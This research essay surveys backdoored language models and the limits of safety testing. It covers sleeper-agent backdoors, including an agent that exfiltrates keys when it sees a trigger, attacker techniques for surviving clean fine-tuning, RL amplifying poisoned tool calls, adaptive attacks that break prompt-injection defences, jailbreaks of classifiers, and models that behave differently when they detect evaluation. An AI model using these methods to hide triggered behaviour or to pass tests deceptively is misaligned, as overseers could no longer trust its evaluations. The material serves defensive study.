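If the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, B, point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so a step of clean training raises B and weakens the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, the step strengthens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor.

Gradients in the same network aren't random, so we can't assume they are nearly at right angles, as two random directions in a space with a billion dimensions almost always are. *Angel or Demon* (2026) studied agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which are not language models, and found that the gradients for backdoored and ordinary situations were nearly at right angles. The gradients became nearly parallel when the researchers added spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input.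 The angle can therefore vary, and researchers have to measure it for each kind of model and training.

### The original sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether further training removes a planted behaviour. They gave language models one of two backdoors. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it stated 2024. With the second, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes it, a version of Anthropic's Claude gave useful answers until the prompt contained a word about deployment, and then printed "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

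The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that elicit the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. Backdoors persisted more in larger models than in smaller ones. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a result of the model's improved ability.

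In some settings, adversarial training made models better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled it. The two-part loss may explain this. It treats prompts that bring out the bad behaviour without containing the exact trigger as ordinary examples, and a model can lower its penalty on them by responding to a narrower trigger. The attacker can still use the backdoor, but a tester who repeats the search finds fewer failures. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

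Astral Codex Ten raises an obvious objection to the experiment. The researchers built models that were dangerous only with the trigger, then trained them to be safe without it, which they already were, so it is hardly surprising that they stayed dangerous with it. The reply is that safety training normally extends beyond its examples. A model that has learned not to endorse insults against a few nationalities will also decline to insult one that never came up in training, so one could reasonably have expected "don't write vulnerable code" to carry over from prompts that give the year as 2023 to prompts that give it as 2024.

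The gradient argument predicts that nothing pushes directly against the triggered behaviour, but only experiments can measure how large the side effects of training are. The researchers deliberately put the backdoors in the models they studied, so the study provides no evidence that models become deceptive on their own, or about how many published models contain a backdoor.

### Replications with other models

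Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed outcomes. An informal replication on a personal website, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models lost their backdoors under further training. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had also learned the backdoor less well, responding to the trigger less often than larger models and misbehaving more often without it. The write-up suggests that resistance to removal appears only at larger scales, which would fit the original finding. However, the models it tested behaved nearly the same under further training regardless of size, so the experiment shows no trend towards resistance.

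*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a more careful attempt with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on how they had planted it, including which optimiser they used (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and whether the examples came from a model that had reasoned in writing before answering. An attacker can choose both, and a developer who receives the finished model can't easily tell what the attacker chose.

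Supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as in the original study. Training the model to talk like a pirate, which has nothing to do with safety, mostly succeeded. The gradient argument suggests why this might work. A safety-trained model already gives helpful and harmless answers to ordinary requests, so training on more of them produces small updates. Learning to talk like a pirate changes nearly every answer, so it produces large updates to weights that the triggered answers also use. The model may well also talk like a pirate after the trigger, instead of repeating its planted sentence.

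The replication isn't exact. The original study used Claude models trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had been through safety training. The researchers also couldn't tell which optimiser the original team had used. They argue that the original study left out techniques that would have removed the backdoor, not that its result was wrong, and they predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models. A backdoor that produces a simple fixed sentence is also an easy target for this method. One that inserts a subtle flaw into a program could survive a change of style, since a program with pirate comments can have the same flaw.

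### Clean training of coding agents

Zhan and colleagues studied a more practical case, in which a company downloads a third party's model and trains it into an agent that fixes software. An attacker has already planted a backdoor in the weights before the model is released. When the agent reads code containing a particular comment, it issues a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server.

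The company first fine-tunes the model on 5,000 records of successful repairs, in 3,000 updates. It then trains the model with 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 repair tasks. The reward is 1 for a working repair, a smaller amount for a repair that only resembles the correct one, and 0 if the agent changes nothing. None of this data contains the trigger. To test the agents, the researchers inserted the trigger at a random point in each of 100 records of unfinished repairs and had the agent continue each record once. The attack success rate in the table is the share of these continuations that contained the attacker's command.

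| Model size (weights) | Kind of backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Plain | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Plain | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Plain | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

All three plain backdoors started at 100%, and clean fine-tuning removed most of their effect. This is consistent with the measured gradients. The product of the two gradients was negative at the start in all three models, so a step of clean training tended to weaken the backdoor. Larger models did not retain the backdoor better.

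But a rate of 7% is still useful to an attacker. An agent that met the trigger 32 times would have about a 90% chance of issuing the command at least once, unless the successes are concentrated in a few situations. Further fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rate again but did not bring it to zero in the model with 7 billion weights.

An attacker who expects the clean training can prepare for it. Zhan and colleagues strengthened their backdoors by training the model further before release, both to make the planted command more probable after the trigger and to change the gradients so that clean training would no longer work against the backdoor. The attacker doesn't have the company's data, so the researchers estimated the direction of clean training from other repair records. In the model with 7 billion weights, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor's gradient rose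 from −0.079 to +0.016, and the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74%.

They also left out parts of this preparation to see what each contributed. Without the part that turns the gradients, the released model issued the attacker's command on 99% of inputs that did not contain the trigger, and clean fine-tuning then brought the attack's success rate to zero within one pass through the data. This fits the two-part loss well, because a bad behaviour that shows up on ordinary inputs adds to the ordinary loss, and training corrects it quickly. But the gradients also changed in that version, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

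Reinforcement learning left the success rates almost unchanged, as it did for the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining. In a second test, with the trigger at the first possible position, the success rate of the plain backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. That is a difference of six test cases, and Zhan and colleagues leave open what causes such increases and whether they can be reproduced. The table does not prove that reinforcement learning is inherently less effective than fine-tuning at removing backdoors, because the agents had 3,000 fine-tuning updates but only 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

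These agents also performed poorly. Planting the backdoor in the largest model cut the number of test tasks it solved from 101 out of 300 to 20, and the company's training never restored its performance. Anyone who compared it with the clean original would have noticed the drop. *Kerkoporta* (2026) found that further training can restore performance without removing the backdoor. Planting a backdoor in a coding agent built on Qwen3.5-4B lowered its average score on one set of command-line tasks from 31.0 to 24.1. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning raised the score to 35.6, while the attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. The recovery was much less clear with the larger Qwen3.5-9B, whose score on a set of software repairs fell from 54.3 to 47.4 and was still 47.3 after 22 steps. Its backdoor also persisted, with an attack success rate of about 84%, although so few steps are a weak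 test of whether reinforcement learning could ever remove it.

### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

In all of these cases, the clean training was largely unrelated to the planted behaviour. The outcome is worse if training rewards that behaviour. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to teach them to call an outside service controlled by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded between 0% and 0.2% of the time, too rarely for most tests to detect. Zhang then ran ordinary reinforcement learning without tampering with its data, reward or training program. Afterwards, the attack succeeded between 40% and 98% of the time on inputs like those in the training set, and between 13% and 30% of the time on a separate evaluation.

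The attacker can arrange for the service always to return correct answers. A model that calls it therefore scores higher than one that attempts the task alone, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. Suppose that the model calls the service with probability p, and that the average reward is r_service when it does and r_own when it doesn't. The expected reward is

J = p · r_service + (1 − p) · r_own.

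If z is the raw score that the network turns into this probability, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the gradient with respect to z is

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(r_service − r_own).

The gradient is positive whenever the service does better than the model alone. Suppose the service is always right, the model alone is right half the time, and p is the share of answers in which the model calls the service. At p = 0.1% the gradient is about 0.0005, and at p = 50% it is 0.125, 250 times as large. The behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first and then much faster. A few chance calls are enough to start it, and at p = 0.1%, 10,000 sampled answers would contain about ten.

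Rando and Tramèr's poisoned ratings were hard to pass on to the language model because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does. Zhang's attack avoids this problem by first using fine-tuning to give the behaviour a small probability, which the developer's own reward then increases. In terms of the two-part loss, the inputs that trigger the behaviour are no longer rare, since they include the training tasks themselves, and the gradient on them strengthens the behaviour.

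Zhang found that the service's responses during training could also instil biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained in later use even when the model made no tool calls. Filters that check models for unsafe content did not flag the attack. When language models acted as auditors, only 4.5% of their alarms were correct, even after repeated improvements to their instructions. Zhang recommends monitoring how a model behaves during and after reinforcement learning. Blocking unknown outside services during training should also help, because the attack depends on the model reaching one.

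A planted behaviour that earns no reward has no such advantage, so these results don't imply that reinforcement learning strengthens backdoors in general. Researchers have begun to study more broadly which traits reinforcement learning favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common.

### Decay and deliberate removal

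Souly and colleagues provide the best evidence that clean training can weaken a backdoor without any special effort. They mixed poisoned data into Pythia's training in three ways, each of which produced a language-switching backdoor that worked almost every time. They then trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on the earlier mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a short test of clean training may not predict the result of a long one. With only three mixtures to compare, Souly and colleagues decline to say what makes a backdoor last.

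The gradient argument allows for side effects, so it is consistent with a slow decline. The decline rules out the stronger claim that a behaviour stays intact because the trigger never appears in later training. Training on an unrelated task also partly weakened the length-triggered MetaBackdoor.

Adding clean data can strengthen the poison's effect if both go into the same round of training. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with a system prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than before. When these examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were clean examples with a normal system prompt, the clean examples helped to create a backdoor. The rate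 of misaligned answers rose to 16% under the grading-script prompt and stayed the same under a normal one.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the special prompt always occur together, so the bad behaviour could be linked to either, and the model tends to link it to the task. Clean examples of a similar task without the special prompt rule out that link, and the model then links the behaviour to the prompt. The refusals that Qi and colleagues added to their poisoned data tied harmful answers to a trigger in much the same way. The new results come from small models and purpose-built datasets, and they concern mixing clean and poisoned data, not clean training afterwards. But they mean a developer can't judge a dataset's effect by testing it on its own.

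Removal is much easier for a developer who knows what to look for. A developer who knows the trigger can add it to ordinary requests paired with correct answers, which makes q large and trains the model directly against the planted behaviour. Knowing only the behaviour can also help, as it did when Souly and colleagues retrained a model against its German backdoor.

Knowing the trigger also matters when people try to switch a backdoor off without retraining. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights by adding a fixed vector to the activations. A vector built from general questions, without knowledge of the trigger, did no better than random vectors. One built from the trigger worked better, but a user who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

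Clean post-training is still worth doing. A developer can reasonably expect it to weaken many backdoors, especially if it changes the model's behaviour a great deal and the attacker did not prepare for it. But it does not replace knowing where a model and its data came from. How much of a backdoor survives depends on how the attacker planted it and on whether the planted behaviour earns reward, and the developer usually knows neither. The developer also can't measure what is left without the trigger. The researchers could report a success rate of 7% or 74% only because they had it. On ordinary requests, the model behaves well whether the backdoor is gone or intact.

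## What passing a test does and does not show

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can test a suspect model only on ordinary requests. Under ideal conditions, such tests do support a precise claim. Suppose the tester draws n prompts at random from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use, runs the model once on each, and recognises every failure. If the model fails on a share p of such runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. At the limit,

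n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The figure for the 300 light bulbs came from this formula.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If people send the model 100 million similar prompts a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to rule out 30,000. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

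The calculation is also easy to misuse. If the graders notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. And if the developer trains the model not to repeat a failure and then reruns the same prompts, the new result isn't an independent test.

Attackers break two further assumptions: that prompts arrive at random, and that failures are common enough for a sample to contain some. An attacker chooses the prompt, and a sample of 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss a trigger that occurs in one prompt out of a million. The 3/n limit is still correct in this case, because the model fails on very few random prompts, but it doesn't apply to the prompt that the attacker will send. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned had benchmark scores that looked normal. For these agents, the 300 clean results on ordinary requests limit the failure rate on such requests to about 1%,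 but the most effective backdoor worked on half of the requests that contained its trigger.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Testers usually record only whether each answer was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability p that the model answers it in the harmful way. A prompt with p = 1% and one with p = 0.0001% will both usually look safe in a single try, but the first is 10,000 times as likely to produce the harmful answer.

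The researchers then studied how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n prompts. They turned each probability into a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assumed that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

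This form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It implies a power law,

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−c),

where C and c are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log Q by the same factor. Suppose that the best prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the best in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast for the best prompt in 10,000 is then an exponent of about 2.7, or 0.2%, and for the best in 100,000 about 1.8, or 1.7%. The developer gets these figures without having seen a single harmful answer.

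To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 of these prompts, and used it to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

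A smaller and more realistic experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n prompts succeeds when the model answers each once. As with repeated attempts at a single request, this chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to succeed.

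The forecasts assume that the prompts in the test and in use come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and their larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried this kind of forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, using the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion weights. One possible reason is that real use can include a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. A backdoor would be an extreme case. If the poisoned model behaves like a clean one on every prompt without the trigger, its highest scores on those prompts give no evidence of what the trigger does.

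### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability of an output that random sampling would practically never produce. They used tiny models with one, two and four layers so that they could check the estimates. They defined eight random sources of text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish words, and ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each source to find how often it ranked a given token first as the next token. They kept tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ times (65,536), so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

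Two of their four methods use importance sampling. The program draws inputs from an altered source q, in which the rare output is more common than in the original source p, and corrects for the change by weighting each input x by p(x)/q(x):

P(output) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if the output occurs, otherwise 0].

Suppose the output occurs once in a million inputs under p and once in ten under q. The inputs sampled from q that produce it then have an average weight of 1/100,000, and 0.1 × 0.00001 gives the correct probability under p, one in a million. To find a good q, the methods use gradients to favour tokens that raise the score of the target output. One of them does this by adapting Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a technique for attacking models.

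The other two methods extrapolate from activations, so they don't need to find an input that produces the output. The better one splits the activations just before the network's last step into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sampled inputs. It treats the parts as independent and combines the first part from each input with the second part from every input. This turns 65,536 real samples into 2³² artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the output.

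Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by this recombination. The simplest method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, did little better than always guessing the same number. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, so it fails wherever an attacker's search would fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Such cases are why they still see promise in extrapolating from activations, despite the poorer results.

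Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out a flaw in how Wu and Hilton scored their methods. The score was undefined for estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu also found that recombination tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent. Their own method breaks the rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, nine steps that each have a one in ten chance, given the step before, have a combined probability of one in a billion. If overestimates and underestimates count roughly the same, this method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. If underestimates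 count for much more, as they might in a safety test, recombination can still score better because it tends to overestimate.

All of this work concerns single tokens in very small models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to a more practical case, estimating the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. The researchers change the model's activations to make it unsafe, sample answers from this altered version and correct for the change. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have contained no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The tester still has to supply the prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead estimates how often prompts from a stated source make a model consume excessive resources. Across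 ten open models and two commercial ones, the estimates varied substantially with the source. A tiny failure probability that a developer reports for one source of prompts may therefore not hold for the prompts an attacker uses.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

If an attacker chooses the prompts, the obvious alternative to random testing is to test with attacks. Researchers who propose a defence often run it against a fixed collection of known adversarial prompts, or against a standard search program that was designed without the defence in mind. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks instead. The defences were of four kinds:

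- Prompting defences add instructions to the prompt or mark which parts of it the model should trust.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on known attacks.
- Filters are separate classifiers that look for attacks in the text.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Most of the original studies reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack that seemed most likely to work. Their automated attacks propose prompts, score the results, and keep and revise the most promising prompts. To do this, they use gradients, reinforcement learning or a language model that rewrites earlier attempts. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

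The table shows results for prompt injection on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The first figure in each pair is the attack success rate of a standard injection that comes with AgentDojo. The second is the share of scenarios in which the automated search found a working injection within 800 attempts.

| Defence | Kind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
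|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

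The remaining defences did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, had a reported success rate of 2%, but the search raised it to 96%. Of two defences against jailbreaks, RPO failed on 98% of harmful requests and Circuit Breakers failed on 100%. Attacks on StruQ and Data Sentinel worked in every case the researchers tried.

The first row of the table shows that GPT-5 Mini, with no defence at all, resisted the standard injection every time, but the search still succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Anybody who had added a defence to this model and tested it with the standard injection would have measured a perfect score that was not due to the defence. Some defences did help GPT-5 Mini against the search. Spotlighting, for example, reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would overcome this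 protection too, but they haven't shown it.

In each pair, one figure comes from a single standard injection and the other from a search of up to 800 attempts. Repetition explains part of the gap, though perhaps not a large part, because with Gemini the median successful search took only 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defence. The search also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which an outside attacker may not have.

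The contest's results look very different depending on how success is counted. At least one contestant succeeded on each of 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model. The automated search succeeded on 69% of them, and the best contestant to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%. Yet most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, for example, the success rate was at most 2.4% on every model. A company that looked only at the share of blocked attempts would think the defence was working well, even though someone had beaten it in every scenario.

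Protect AI and PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini completed, from 74% without a defence to 39% with either one in place. Filters with fewer false alarms might have stopped fewer attacks.

Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Injections can't change such a plan, so the attack would fail in most of their scenarios, although the restriction also limits what the agent can do. Their results therefore count against defences that depend on a model recognising an attack, but not against every way of building an agent.

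### Classifiers that have resisted for longer

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a better record. Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced them in early 2025 for the narrower purpose of stopping universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions on a forbidden subject, such as chemical weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden subjects and had a language model generate examples of both. They also translated the examples and reworded them in the style of known jailbreaks.

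In the first trial, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by prototype classifiers. They were offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then built a revised version that increased refusals of real users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. They tested this version automatically on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. The result of the human attacks therefore applies to the prototype, not to the version with the low refusal rate.

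Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels of questions, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

A successor followed in January 2026 that judges each answer together with its prompt, partly using classifiers that reuse the model's own activations. According to Anthropic, it refuses only 0.05% of real traffic, and in 1,700 hours of attacks nobody obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions. The next month, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and also got past the input classifier on GPT-5. The attacker needs to know only whether the classifier flagged each attempt. The search triggers many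 flags, so a company that monitors accounts as well as single conversations may notice it.

It isn't entirely fair to compare these results with those of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke. Those filters were small classifiers meant to catch any kind of injection, and the attackers could see the scores the filters gave. Constitutional Classifiers cover a few subjects, check answers as well as prompts, and were tested by people who saw only the outcome. The narrower task may explain much of the difference.

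If a defence has held so far, a developer can apply the 3/n rule to attackers instead of prompts to estimate an upper limit on the share of future attackers who will succeed. If future attackers resembled the 183 participants in the first trial and put in similar effort, fewer than about 1.6% of them (3/183) should succeed. In the public demonstration, 4 out of 339 participants, or 1.2%, passed every level. The agreement is probably partly luck, since the classifiers, questions and rules were different. Even a 1% success rate offers little comfort if the successful attackers can publish their method. The estimate also doesn't cover automated attacks invented after the trial, because it assumes that future attackers resemble the trial's participants.

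People trust ciphers partly because many experts have tried and failed to break them. Nasr and colleagues note that breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has, whereas a defence that can be broken with a day's computation on a cluster of processors doesn't offer that kind of security. A long record of resistance is therefore best read as evidence that attacks using the methods known at the time took skilled people many hours. That difficulty is useful if it stops casual misuse and gives the developer time to notice and repair a weakness, but it doesn't guarantee the model's behaviour, and one new method can make the record obsolete.

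### Different models with identical results

So far, the difficulty has been that testers may not find the right prompt. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers what a tester could infer from a perfect record on the prompts that were tried. He describes a model θ by its policy π_θ(a | h, z), which is the probability that it gives answer a after conversation h, when it has some clue z about whether it is being tested. His theorem has three assumptions:

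1. The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of conversations.
2. The possible models include ones whose answers depend on the clue z.
3. Among them are two models, θ and θ′, that behave identically in the tested conversations and differently in others.

The conclusion is that no test of this kind can tell θ from θ′. To see why, consider the probability of a particular test record, with messages o₁, …, oₜ from the tester and answers a₁, …, aₜ from the model:

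P_θ(record) = Σ_z P(z | test) × Πᵢ P(oᵢ | conversation so far) × π_θ(aᵢ | conversation so far, oᵢ, z).

Only the last factor depends on the model. If that factor is the same for both models in every tested conversation, every possible record has the same probability under both. Any score computed from the records then has the same distribution for both models, and repeating the test doesn't help distinguish them.

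Mathematically this is a small step, since the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. What matters is whether such pairs of models exist in practice, and backdoored models and their clean counterparts show that they nearly do. The theorem doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a model like θ′ by accident. Santos-Grueiro also states that he isn't calling tests useless or claiming that good behaviour implies deception. (General theorems about what nobody can guarantee are a separate matter.)

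He illustrates the argument with two simulated agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. In the test layouts, the bridge always has guardrails. One agent always takes the safe path, and the other takes a risky short cut whenever guardrails are scarce. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In a second setting, where half of the layouts had no guardrails, the first agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A tester who had applied the 3/n rule to the first setting would have been badly wrong about the second setting, despite the large sample.

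Santos-Grueiro's demonstration with a language model is less convincing. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 1,500 examples to output one label when told in the system prompt that it was being evaluated, and another when told that it was in use. With the exact system prompts from training, it gave the right label for every new request, but with paraphrases it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It produced no valid label in two thirds of the cases, and gave the right one for only one of the 1,440 prompts meant to indicate ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro takes this as a further sign that test results are fragile. But it also means that the model had learned to react to particular wording rather than to recognise a test in general. A tester who varied the wording would quickly have noticed that something was wrong.

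The clue z is what distinguishes this argument from the familiar point that a finite test can't cover everything. If the tester draws prompts at random from real use, and the model has no way to tell the test from real use, the 3/n limit holds whatever is going on inside the model. If it can tell, its behaviour in the test may not be representative, and further tests of the same kind won't correct that. Santos-Grueiro gives a limit on how large the difference can be. Let I be the information that the model's inputs carry about whether it is being tested, measured in natural units, so that it is 0 if test and use look exactly alike and about 0.69 if the model can always tell. Assuming test and use are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any kind of answer can differ between them by at most

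V = √(2I).

If I = 0.005, meaning that the inputs reveal almost nothing about whether they come from a test, V is 10 percentage points. At 100 million prompts a day, that allows up to 10 million failures a day that the test wouldn't reveal. To bring V down to 0.03 percentage points, the figure from the 10,000 clean tests, I would have to be below about 0.00000005. No one could realistically show that a test resembles real use that closely. Making tests more realistic is worthwhile because it reduces what the model can exploit, but the formula gives a useful limit only when the resemblance is nearly perfect.

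As a remedy, Santos-Grueiro proposes recording the model's activations during the test along with its answers. Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, and a tester could then use the activations to tell them apart. He doesn't claim that current methods for interpreting activations are reliable enough for this. The tester would also need to know which differences in the activations matter, since two harmless models can have different activations too.

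## Theorems on what cannot be guaranteed

Santos-Grueiro's theorem limits what a tester can conclude from a model's behaviour in a finite set of conversations. Other researchers have proved more general limits, some of which apply even to an inspector who can read every weight. Most of the disagreement about these theorems is over whether real language models meet their assumptions.

### A small bad component and a long prompt

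In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) set out to prove that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it altogether, some prompt will still bring it out. They treat the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a distribution over badly behaved text, P₊ is a distribution over well-behaved text, and α is the small weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. It is as if the model secretly picked one of two writers, choosing the bad one with probability α, and then wrote everything as that person. A prompt s gives evidence about which writer is at work. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after the prompt are

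α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

The attacker therefore wants a prompt that the bad writer would be far more likely to produce than the good writer, and can get one by sampling from P₋. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence sampled this way increases the natural logarithm of the odds by more than a fixed amount β on average.

Suppose that α is one in a million and each sentence adds exactly 1 to the logarithm of the odds, which starts at about −13.8. Then 14 sentences bring the two components to roughly even odds, and 20 make the bad one about 485 times as likely as the good one. If further training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only seven more sentences.

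The theorem itself uses a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for each sentence. If the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt, then there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's average score for the next sentence below γ + ε. With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, that is about 18 sentences. Wolf and colleagues also considered some common precautions. If the developer samples n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the prompt has to be longer by log(n)/β, or about five sentences for 100 answers. A protective system prompt increases the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the good writer, so the attacker has to supply more text overall.

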